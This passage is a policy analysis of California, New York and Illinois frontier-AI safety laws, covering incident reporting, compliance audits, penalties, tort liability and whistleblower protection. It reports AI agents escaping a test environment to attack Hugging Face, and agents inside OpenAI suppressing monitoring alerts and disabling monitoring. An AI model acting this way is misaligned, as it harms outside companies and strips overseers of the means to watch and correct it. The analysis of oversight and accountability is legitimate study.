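The main argument for a wider reporting duty is that developers know much more about these events than governments do. The Institute for Law & AI argues that companies might otherwise be reluctant to disclose serious events, and that evidence from real incidents can help resolve disagreements about the risks. The attack on Hugging Face supports this, because it gave lawmakers direct evidence that a group of agents could escape a test and attack another company. Lawmakers got that evidence because Hugging Face noticed the attack and OpenAI chose to publish, and they can't count on either happening next time.

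Politicians and OpenAI drew similar lessons. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, considers it a mistake that the law didn't cover the attack (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). He and lawmakers from New York and Illinois called the agents' behavior "a warning shot to us all" and asked the leading AI companies for an industry-wide safety agreement (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026).

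OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The proposal, as quoted by Engadget, would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. That would address developers' failure to notice what their own models are doing. But the quoted wording doesn't mention telling the state what the monitoring finds, and it wouldn't cover an attack that destroyed a company's data without exposing any of it.

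One objection to a wider duty is that officials would receive too many trivial reports. Suppose developers ran 10 million agent tests a month and had to report every attempt to leave a test environment. If 1 test in 10,000 involved such an attempt, the state would receive 1,000 reports a month, most of them about harmless errors. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, says that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, but it also describes how to triage that information as an important choice for the state.

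This is a good objection to reporting every near miss individually, but a much weaker one to a duty to report successful break-ins. That duty would have covered the break-ins at Hugging Face and the three organizations in Anthropic's disclosure. Developers could report quarterly totals of failed attempts, with details only for the most serious.

A second concern is security. A detailed account of how a model escaped could help an attacker or another model do the same, and a state office that collected such accounts would be an attractive target. California lists SB 53 submissions on the page for Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, which suggests that staff used to sensitive information will handle them. SB 53 also requires the state to limit access to reports about internal use, but it has no equally explicit rule for reports about released models. A developer could leave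 the technical details out of its first report and send them once officials had a secure way to receive them, so this concern affects what a report should contain more than whether the developer should file one.

Fear of liability is harder to deal with. The exemption from public records laws keeps reports from journalists and competitors, but it doesn't clearly stop a victim's lawyer from obtaining them in a lawsuit. A company's lawyers may therefore read an unclear definition narrowly. This problem could be worse in Illinois, where reports go directly to the Attorney General, who can sue the company for violating the act.

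In aviation, pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't enforce the rules, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally won't penalize an unintentional violation that a pilot reports within 10 days. A similar rule might lead AI developers to report more frankly. But pilots usually share the danger with their passengers, while an AI company may profit from taking risks with other people's systems. Protection from penalties would be easier to justify for near misses than for attacks that have already harmed someone.

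Voluntary sharing could fill part of the gap. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, though it is unclear how the agreement works in practice (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The agreement could help one developer fix a weakness that another had found, but it doesn't give the government or the victims of an attack any right to the information.

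Faster reporting is most useful while an incident is still going on, because officials can warn other possible victims, but early reports tend to be less accurate. OpenAI could have told a regulator on 23 July that its agents were probably responsible, but METR's account of what the agents had done didn't appear until late August. A short deadline works better if the developer must also correct its first report later, which none of the three states clearly requires.

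New York may be able to widen its reporting rules without a new statute. MultiState notes that the RAISE Act lets the Department of Financial Services consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". The department couldn't rewrite the act's definition of a critical safety incident, but it could try to separately require developers to report stolen weights or break-ins that injured nobody. Developers would probably object that the legislature had already considered and replaced a broader list.

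## Who checks the developers: independent audits

Almost everything the states and the public learn about a frontier model under these laws comes from its developer. California and New York don't require anyone outside the company to check that information. Illinois will from 2028, when large frontier developers must start hiring an independent auditor every year.

### Why only Illinois requires an audit

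California nearly became the first state to require audits. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener agreed to add them to SB 53, according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill. Large developers would have needed an audit every year from 2030, giving the small AI auditing industry four years to grow. The committee compared self-assessment to letting students "grade their own exams" and argued that the public shouldn't expect developers to do it honestly.

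The auditor would have checked whether a developer followed its safety protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to support meaningful conclusions about the developer's practices. The state could also have penalized auditors who broke the rules.

Legislators removed the audit requirement before passing the bill. A later analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53*, lists the removal among the recent amendments. Wiener held discussions with TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies, and Anthropic gave technical help, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. Their involvement doesn't establish who wanted the audits removed.

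The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists California bills besides SB 53 that once contained audit requirements, including bills on health care algorithms and companion chatbots. As of July 2026, none of these requirements had become law.

New York also dropped an audit requirement, though accounts differ on what it required and when it was removed. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says the state initially passed a requirement similar to Illinois's, then removed it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. Capitol News Illinois describes New York's version as a single audit when a developer first reached a certain size. The California committee called audits arguably the most significant difference between the RAISE Act and SB 53, but it cited an earlier version of the New York bill, which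 may differ from the text that passed in June 2025.

In Illinois, three trade groups (NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress) opposed the bill's audit requirement as premature. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill, and legislators kept the requirement.

### How the Illinois audit works

Illinois's audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The act requires the developer to "annually retain" an auditor but sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. If a developer hired its auditor in June 2028 and received the report in February 2029, the public might not see any results until March 2029.

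An early audit would have little to examine, because Illinois's framework duty also begins on 1 January 2028. The auditor could look at how the company followed its California framework in earlier years, but the Illinois act doesn't clearly require this.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists. The developer chooses the auditor without needing state approval. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result.

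The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid note-taking or copying, if this protects trade secrets, security or public safety.

The audit covers Section 10 of the act, which contains the duties on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal use, misleading statements and redactions. It doesn't directly cover the duty to report critical safety incidents, which is in Section 15. The framework must describe the company's procedures for identifying incidents, so an auditor could check whether the company followed them, but wouldn't have to determine whether it reported every incident to the state on time.

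This may be an oversight. The act lets developers follow a federal law instead of the state's if the federal law is at least equivalent, and one condition is that the federal law requires audits of incident reporting. A federal audit would thus have to cover incident reporting, which the Illinois audit doesn't clearly cover.

In the audit report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and recommend any improvements. The auditor must also explain the methods used, disclose conflicts of interest and assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real power to carry out the rules. For example, an auditor might ask whether the head of safety has ever tried to delay a release and, if so, what happened.

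The developer has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state emergency management agency. The state can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact it, so officials may learn nothing new. A separate provision makes confidential any unredacted reports "in the possession of" the state, which implies that officials may sometimes obtain one, perhaps in an investigation.

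The developer doesn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations, though an unfavorable report could still help the Attorney General prove that the developer had violated its framework. But the act doesn't require the auditor to warn the state about an urgent danger. If an auditor found in March that a company had skipped a safety test on a model with 10 million users, and delivered the report in June, officials might not learn about the skipped test until July.

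### Three different things to check

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls Illinois the first state to mandate independent "safety audits of frontier AI models". That description could mislead readers, because the auditor examines the company's compliance and doesn't have to test any model. An outsider could check three different things:

| Question | How an outsider would answer it | Do the state laws require it? |
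|---|---|---|
| Does the developer follow its framework? | Compare the company's records and conduct with its promises | Only Illinois, from 2028 |
| Is the framework adequate? | Judge whether its tests, thresholds and safeguards would keep the risk low | No |
| Is the model safe? | Test the model and try to defeat its safeguards | No |

Suppose a company promises in its framework to give each model a 20-question biology test before release and to have a committee "consider" the result. A new model answers 19 questions correctly, which suggests that it can provide a great deal of information about making pathogens. The committee discusses this for half an hour and approves the release, and the company publishes an accurate summary. An auditor who finds the test results and the meeting minutes should report that the company complied.

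A second company promises to block 99 percent of 5,000 dangerous test requests. Its safeguards block 4,930, or 98.6 percent, and it releases the model anyway. The auditor should report this deviation if it is material. The second company's audit report will look worse than the first's, even though its model may be much safer.

A developer with a weak framework can therefore pass the audit more easily than one with a strict framework. A better auditor can't solve this problem, because it comes from the lack of a safety standard. A public audit could make it worse by giving companies another reason to promise less.

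A reviewer judging whether the first company's framework is adequate would immediately see that no score on the biology test would stop a release. But even an adequate framework doesn't guarantee a safe model. The second company might write all its test requests in English. An outside tester might then find that 60 percent of the same requests succeed in Zulu, a language a compliance auditor would have no reason to try.

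Testing a model can prove that a safeguard fails, but it can't prove that the safeguard always works. If a tester tries n attacks and none succeeds, a standard statistical rule puts the highest plausible success rate at about

3 ÷ n

If a tester tries 300 attacks and all of them fail, the tester can be 95 percent confident that no more than 1 percent of similar attacks would succeed. This estimate assumes that future attackers will behave like the tester, but a determined attacker will look for methods that nobody has tried.

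A compliance audit is still useful because, without one, outsiders usually can't tell whether a company ran the tests it described. The Illinois audit also covers the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor should notice if a company claims in its transparency report that a model failed a dangerous task but its records show the model succeeded. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights defends the audit partly because it is modest. An auditor can check whether a company kept a specific promise even though experts still disagree about how to measure safety.

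That defense works only if the promises are specific. NYU Stern says several companies' frameworks contain commitments too vague to audit, such as "we may also solicit external expert input". A company could keep that promise without ever asking for outside advice. The 2025 version of SB 53 would have exposed the problem by requiring the auditor to assess the protocol's clarity. The Illinois act doesn't require a finding on clarity, and it lets the auditor recommend improvements only to how the company ensures compliance.

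### California's designated assessors and auditor register

Newsom signed two laws on AI assessment on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets California designate independent verification organizations, which are outside assessors with proven expertise in AI risks. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. Neither law requires frontier developers to hire an assessor or auditor.

SB 813 gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for choosing organizations and the procedures for removing them. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), sets no date for designating the first organization. An organization's first yearly report can come no sooner than 12 months after its designation, so the legislature probably won't receive a report before 2029.

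To qualify, an organization must show that it can assess the risks of an AI system, employ technical experts and remain independent of the companies it assesses. It may charge them market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

The law expressly states that it doesn't require developers to use one of these organizations or undergo an audit before releasing a model. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, also describes the framework as voluntary but presents the law as "establishing independent, third-party evaluations". More precisely, the law establishes a process for deciding who is qualified to carry out those evaluations.

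A developer might still hire a designated organization to reassure customers or insurers. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, a court can also treat an audit that meets an identified standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence. But the companies most likely to volunteer for an audit are those that expect to do well, so the law is least likely to reach careless developers.

The law's definitions are also confusing. It defines a verification organization as a kind of "AI auditor", and an AI auditor as someone who audits compliance with state law. But another provision lets verification organizations register without performing such audits. A group like METR, which tests models but doesn't audit legal compliance, should probably qualify, but clearer wording would remove the doubt.

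AB 1405 requires the same agency to open its register by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a covered AI audit in California without registering. SB 813 defines a covered audit as a check of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. The public will be able to report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency will be able to investigate, remove the auditor and refer the case to the Attorney General.

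California's register applies to anyone who sells a covered audit, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to buy one. The register could still affect Illinois audits. An auditor checking a San Francisco company for Illinois would examine much the same framework that SB 53 requires, so California could argue that the auditor must register there. The first Illinois audits can begin a year before the register has to open.

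### What SB 813 lost

SB 813 was a much stronger bill when McNerney introduced it. The original version, summarized in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies that could certify AI models as acceptably safe and withdraw the certificate if a model no longer met their requirements. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

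That presumption would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. If one private certifier approved nearly every applicant, a careless developer could have gone there and gained the same legal advantage as a careful developer with a demanding certifier. The Attorney General could have refused to renew the lenient certifier's designation, but each designation would have lasted three years.

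A later version replaced these bodies with a seven-member California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. The commission would have written minimum standards for complying with state law and more demanding "advanced safety" standards, which verification organizations would have applied. Among other things, the advanced standards would have covered whether a model had reached an appropriate level of risk for its purpose, a safety question that the Illinois audit doesn't address. Using these standards would still have been voluntary.

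The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a seven-member commission couldn't have enough expertise to set standards for fields as different as health care, finance and cybersecurity. TechNet warned of a growing patchwork of rules as other states wrote their own. Encode, an advocacy group, wanted the legislature to appoint some of the members so that no branch of government could dominate the commission.

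The enacted law replaced the seven-member commission and two-tier standards with working groups. These can draw on more people, which partly answers the Chamber's objection. But the groups only advise the agency, which must set criteria for identifying competent assessors but doesn't have to tell them what level of risk from a model is acceptable.

### How an audit can go wrong

Illinois makes the developer pay its auditor, as companies do for financial audits. A ban on fees that depend on the result stops a developer from paying more for a favorable audit, but the developer can still replace a strict auditor the following year. If an audit firm earns $6 million of its $10 million revenue from one developer, it has a strong reason to keep that developer happy.

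*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the Assembly committee quoted at length, distinguishes third-party evaluators from contractors hired by the developer. It describes third parties as valuable partly because they have no commercial ties to the developer. By that standard, an Illinois auditor is closer to a contractor. A state could instead collect a fee from every large developer and assign the auditors itself. Developers could no longer choose a friendly auditor, but the state would need enough expertise to choose well.

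Illinois bars auditors from having a "financial interest" in the developers they audit, without defining the term. It clearly covers shares, but in accounting it usually means an investment, not a consulting contract. A firm might therefore be allowed to help a developer write its framework for a fee and then audit that framework. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year, and Congress later banned auditors of public companies from doing most kinds of consulting for the companies they audit.

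AB 1405 is broader because it also covers business and employment relationships that could impair an auditor's independence. It bars auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterward. Without that rule, an auditor could apply to the company as soon as the audit ends. But a long ban could make auditors harder to recruit, because many people who understand frontier models want to work at the companies that build them.

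The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups called the AI auditing system "virtually non-existent" in a letter also quoted in the committee's 2026 analysis. There are too few auditors, but the shortage may not be serious for compliance audits. If ten developers each needed six specialists for three months a year, the audits would take 180 months of work, enough for 15 full-time specialists. Thorough tests of every major model would need many more people, with rarer skills.

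NYU Stern replies that firms will train auditors once the law requires developers to hire them. This is plausible, and the 2028 start gives firms some time. But demand alone won't ensure quality, since any firm that meets the loose competence test can compete on price.

Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Those standards exist for financial accounts, but the profession has no established equivalent for frontier AI safety. Accountants' rules for checking other kinds of claims generally require criteria that different auditors could apply consistently, so a promise to use "appropriate safeguards" would be hard to audit under them.

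The trade groups' letter asked for clear standards that companies, courts and the public could rely on. Without them, private auditors have to make subjective judgments. If a developer promised 40 tests and ran 39, one auditor might call the missing test immaterial because it was only 2.5 percent of the total, while another might call it material because it was the only test for loss of control. NYU Stern suggests that the Illinois emergency management agency publish nonbinding guidance on what an adequate audit involves, which would reduce such disagreements without waiting for new legislation.

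The Illinois act guarantees access to "materials" but doesn't mention interviews or use of the model. An auditor could argue that a compliance audit reasonably requires both, because written records may be incomplete. A developer could reply that people aren't materials and that testing a model goes beyond checking compliance. Interviews matter because staff may know that a company ran a required test only after it had decided to release the model.

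Outsiders have audited some algorithms without the company's help. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will commit more crimes, and reported racial bias in its predictions. This kind of audit works only when outsiders can obtain an algorithm's results, so it can't reveal how a developer uses an unreleased model.

Model weights and attack methods are dangerous if the wrong people get them, so some restrictions on auditors are reasonable. But auditors normally keep records to support their conclusions, and without notes they may be unable to defend a finding that the developer disputes. Letting auditors take notes that stay in a secure room on the company's premises would protect the information and preserve the evidence.

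The developer also redacts the published report, as it does its other documents, so readers would have to rely on the developer's description of what it removed.

### Should outsiders also test the models?

Some developers already let outsiders do more than Illinois will require. METR's David Rein tested whether Anthropic's internal monitoring worked, which a compliance auditor might never do. METR also examined how OpenAI's agents behaved during the attack on Hugging Face.

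In a June 2026 essay quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI models to airplanes and proposed mandatory outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, with power to block an unsafe release. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would give evaluators access to the developer's most capable models and unredacted risk reports, and would let them publish their disagreements with the company as long as they protected confidential information.

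This proposal covers whether a company's risk assessment is adequate and whether its models are safe, which the Illinois audit does not. It also suggests government or pooled funding, so evaluators wouldn't depend on one developer's money. Anthropic may benefit if rivals have to meet standards it already meets, but the proposal would also expose Anthropic's own work to public criticism. Anthropic's and OpenAI's support for SB 315 is weaker evidence that the Illinois audit is demanding, because a company can pass that audit by writing promises it can easily keep.

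A developer that signs the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test its model for systemic risks, with two exceptions. It can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through a full assessment. It can also skip the test if it searches early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and can't find any. In that case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

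The second exception is a sensible response to the shortage of evaluators, but a developer could misuse it by offering low pay, two weeks of access and a broad ban on publication. Qualified evaluators might refuse those terms, and the developer could then say that it had found nobody. Regulators could limit this by asking for the terms of the offer. The rule is still closer to a safety check than anything in the three state laws, because the evaluators test the model itself.

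The objection to making such tests compulsory is that a poor test could give false reassurance. Evaluators with too little time might miss a dangerous ability, and a government that treated their approval as proof of safety could let a harmful model through. This is a good reason not to treat a passed test as permission to release a model, but a weaker reason to prevent outsiders from testing at all, since testing can reveal serious weaknesses even if a pass proves little.

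Illinois could improve its audit before 2028 without deciding how safe a model must be. An amendment could guarantee auditors access to staff and models, and require them to report which promises were too vague to check and to send their full reports to the state. Companies would still set their own standards, but officials could see which companies had promised almost nothing.

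## Penalties, liability and whistleblowers

A large frontier developer that breaks one of these laws risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations.

### What a violation costs

All three laws penalize the same four failures, and Illinois adds a fifth:

- not publishing a required document or sending it to the state, or producing one that doesn't meet the law's requirements;
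- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework;
- not reporting a critical safety incident;
- not following the company's own framework;
- in Illinois, not having the yearly audit.

The size of the penalty depends on the violation's "severity," a term none of the laws defines. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a $3 million penalty is 0.015 percent for a company with $20 billion.

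Lawmakers had considered much larger amounts. The RAISE Act as passed allowed $10 million for a first violation of its main safety duties and $30 million for a later one, according to Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422 (Violations)* (2026). California's SB 1047 would have capped the penalty for a first violation at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and for later violations at 30 percent, as Gluck notes. The European Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

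| Law | Highest penalty for one violation | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $20 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.015% |
| RAISE Act as passed | $30 million | 6% | 0.15% |
| SB 1047, for a model that cost $200 million in computing | $60 million | 12% | 0.3% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of revenue or €15 million | At least 3% | 3% |

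The total also depends on how a court counts violations, which the laws don't specify. Suppose a company promises to run a safety test before every release and skips it for ten releases. If each release is a separate violation, the maximum is $10 million in California and $28 million in each of the other two states. If the court treats them all as one continuing violation, the maximum is $1 million in each state.

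Smaller frontier developers face no penalty under these provisions, even for hiding a critical safety incident. California's Attorney General might instead be able to use the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices in general and allows penalties of $2,500 per violation. SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws, which supports this approach. A small developer could answer that the legislature deliberately limited the penalties to large companies.

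### Who can sue, and who can stop a release

Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties. New York and Illinois state that their acts give private citizens no right to sue over violations. SB 53 has no such statement, but it provides for private lawsuits only by whistleblowers.

Enforcement therefore depends on the staff and priorities of one office in each state. In February, Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that California Attorney General Rob Bonta was building an AI accountability program. His office may face political pressure. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that AI-related companies attracted $366 billion in venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit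 into a surplus. Bonta still sued OpenAI in November, but a later attorney general might be more cautious.

None of the three acts lets the state delay a release, withdraw a model or order a company to shut one down. New York's act as passed allowed injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something), but the penalty section in the amended State Senate text doesn't, and neither does the matching Assembly bill. Gluck's comparison nonetheless lists injunctions among New York's current remedies. SB 53 provides for injunctions only to protect whistleblowers.

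New York and Illinois prohibit a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a license, but neither state's act lets officials reject a complete statement because the model is dangerous. A developer that operated for a year without filing would owe $365,000, plus any unpaid fees.

Under other laws, California can seek injunctions against unfair competition and public nuisances, and New York's attorney general can ask a court to stop a business from persistently breaking the law. But a dangerous release doesn't by itself violate any of the three acts, so a court enforcing those acts would most likely order a company to follow its own framework. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and Newsom's November proposals would give California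 its own emergency powers.

### The first year of enforcement

The first known public accusation under SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, said OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for such models, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said the company didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

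OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that its tests and internal experts had found no such ability. But it conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for autonomy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

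If the state sued, a court would have to decide what OpenAI had promised. SB 53 has no rule on whether to read an unclear framework in the company's favor. Its good-faith exception covers only false or misleading statements, so an honest misreading wouldn't excuse a failure to follow the framework. It would probably reduce the penalty, though. Bonta's office declined to confirm or deny an investigation, and no outcome is publicly known ten months later.

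The attack on Hugging Face drew a stronger response. On 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote in a multistate letter to OpenAI that the company had failed to confirm that its isolated test environment was actually isolated. Bonta opened a formal investigation of the attack and later subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a wider inquiry into its cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

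Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that its promises about safety were deceptive. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI said the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack.

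The Associated Press and the Los Angeles Times describe claims under public nuisance and unfair competition law but mention none under SB 53. This is consistent with the state's view that OpenAI didn't have to report the attack. The unfair competition claim could still include violations of SB 53, because unfair competition law covers unlawful practices.

Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). That is far less than SB 53's maximum, but there could be many more violations. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The maximum total would be $200,000 if each incident were one violation, $42.5 million if each of the 17,000 automated actions against Hugging Face counted, and $2.5 billion if OpenAI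 had misled a million customers and each counted separately.

The complaint also notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. These events might support a claim under SB 53 better than the attack does, if the state could prove that the agents deceived OpenAI and that the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI reported these events to the state.

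### Suing after a catastrophe

None of the three acts requires a developer to compensate the victims of a catastrophe. A company whose model contributed to 5,000 deaths would owe nothing under these laws if it had followed its framework, published accurate reports and disclosed the disaster on time.

Victims would have to rely on ordinary tort law, under which people can sue for harm that others wrongfully cause. Illinois's act creates no new right to sue, but the text from the Illinois General Assembly preserves existing rights and remedies. The title of Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* could give the impression that the act rules out tort suits too. The other two laws also preserve existing rights and remedies, and New York's adds that a large developer may still argue that someone else was responsible.

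In a negligence case, victims have to prove that the developer didn't take reasonable care and that this caused their injuries. Showing that the developer broke a promise in its framework would help them prove a lack of reasonable care. If the developer kept its promises, victims would need experts to explain what else it should have done, and the developer could point to competitors that did no more.

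Causation may be harder to prove. Suppose a terrorist uses a model to make a virus. The victims generally have to show that he would more likely than not have failed without the model. If people succeed at a rate of p₁ with the model and p₀ without it, the share of successes that the model accounts for is

(p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁

The model's share of the successes exceeds one half only if the model more than doubles the success rate. In the earlier example, 14 of 40 volunteers succeeded with the model and 3 of 40 without it, so the model accounts for 11 of the 14 successes, or 79 percent. If only 5 volunteers had succeeded with the model, its share would have been 40 percent, and the victims would probably lose without other evidence. A company could also argue that a terrorist with a biology degree is unlike the volunteers.

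The best evidence would be the terrorist's conversations with the model, but the developer may have deleted them. If the terrorist ran an open-weight model on his own computer, the developer never had them. The developer would argue that the terrorist alone was responsible. Courts are more likely to reject that argument if the crime was foreseeable, so a transparency report that warned of this kind of misuse could help the victims.

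Some losses would go uncompensated even with good evidence. In 2019 California's Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a gas leak couldn't recover lost income through negligence claims unless they had also suffered injury or property damage. Most of the $4 billion in lost output from the power-grid attack described earlier would probably be unrecoverable for the same reason.

The developer might also be unable to pay. At $13 million per life, 5,000 deaths would come to $65 billion. A company with $10 billion in assets and insurance could cover about 15 percent of that, and none of the three acts requires developers to carry insurance.

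Product liability law may offer another route. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* describes a suit that treats ChatGPT as a defective product. If courts accept that approach, victims could focus on whether a model was defective instead of how careful its developer was. But courts haven't settled whether software counts as a product, and victims would still have to prove causation.

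### Which employees the laws protect

Employees may be the only people who know that a company has skipped a test or hidden an incident. SB 53 protects "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This leaves out most employees, including salespeople, data center technicians and engineers who work on unrelated products. Late amendments narrowed eligibility, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

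SB 53 also leaves out independent contractors. Gluck's comparison includes them, but the text in AGORA refers only to employees. An outside specialist hired to attack a company's models could therefore lose the contract for reporting what she found, and this part of the law would not protect her.

A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the violation or danger exists, but doesn't have to be right. If a safety researcher reasonably believed that a model could cause an accident that killed 30 people, the danger wouldn't qualify, because 30 deaths are below the threshold for catastrophic risk.

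The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues. It doesn't cover reports to journalists. The list of recipients also omits the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the companies' own incident reports.

The protection is strong for those it covers. An employee who sues over retaliation only has to show that the report probably contributed to it. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway. A court can order temporary relief during the case and make the company pay the employee's legal fees. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee who made the report monthly updates on the investigation.

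California's general whistleblower law covers employees outside safety roles, but mainly when they report violations of the law. Suppose a salesperson learns that her company is about to release a model that gives novices substantial help in making a virus. If the release would break the company's framework, it would violate SB 53, and the general law should protect her if she told the state. If the framework allows the release, she may have no protection, because the release would be lawful.

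Illinois's SB 315 copies California's definition of a covered employee and its test for danger, but not its rules on the burden of proof, temporary relief or legal fees. It also adds the state emergency management agency to the list of recipients. The salesperson would still have better protection in Illinois, because the state's general Whistleblower Act covers any employee who reports, in good faith, a "substantial and specific danger" to employees or the public, even if the conduct is legal and the danger isn't catastrophic.

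SB 315 also amends the Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who discloses a violation of the new law. Unlike the older provisions, the amendment doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure, so it might protect someone who went to a journalist. It refers to a "violation" and not to a belief that one occurred, so a company could argue that it doesn't protect an employee who was honestly mistaken. Illinois's rules probably won't help most employees of California companies, because state employment laws usually cover people who work in the state.

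New York's RAISE Act, as amended, has no whistleblower protections, as Gluck and MultiState report. Sources disagree about this because some describe earlier drafts, which did have them. The National Law Review's summary lists a ban on retaliation, so it probably describes one of those drafts. The omission matters less because New York's general labor law protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. On this point, contractors have better protection in New York than in California, even though only California has whistleblower rules specific to AI.

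Connecticut's SB 5 lacks most of the duties in the shared template, so a whistleblower at a frontier developer there would have fewer violations to report.

### Would larger penalties and liability help?

The argument for larger penalties is that a company might gain more by breaking its framework than it would expect to lose in penalties. Suppose that delaying a release for a month to finish a safety test would cost a developer $100 million in profit. If it skips the test, there is a 20 percent chance that the state will find out and win a $1 million penalty. The expected penalty is only $200,000, so a company that cared only about money would skip the test. The penalty would have to exceed $500 million to change that decision. The European maximum, which would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue, would be enough.

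The standard reply is that companies also care about their reputations. Customers may leave a developer they think is careless, investors may pay less for its shares, and talented researchers may go elsewhere. Companies must already publish their frameworks and summarize their test results, and they may not lie about either. OpenAI published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards before California sued, which is some evidence that public pressure works.

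But OpenAI did this after an attack that the victim had already made public. Concern for reputation does little to deter a failure that nobody outside the company knows about, and the ban on misleading statements doesn't generally require a company to volunteer bad news. Both work better when auditors or whistleblowers can reveal what the company has left out.

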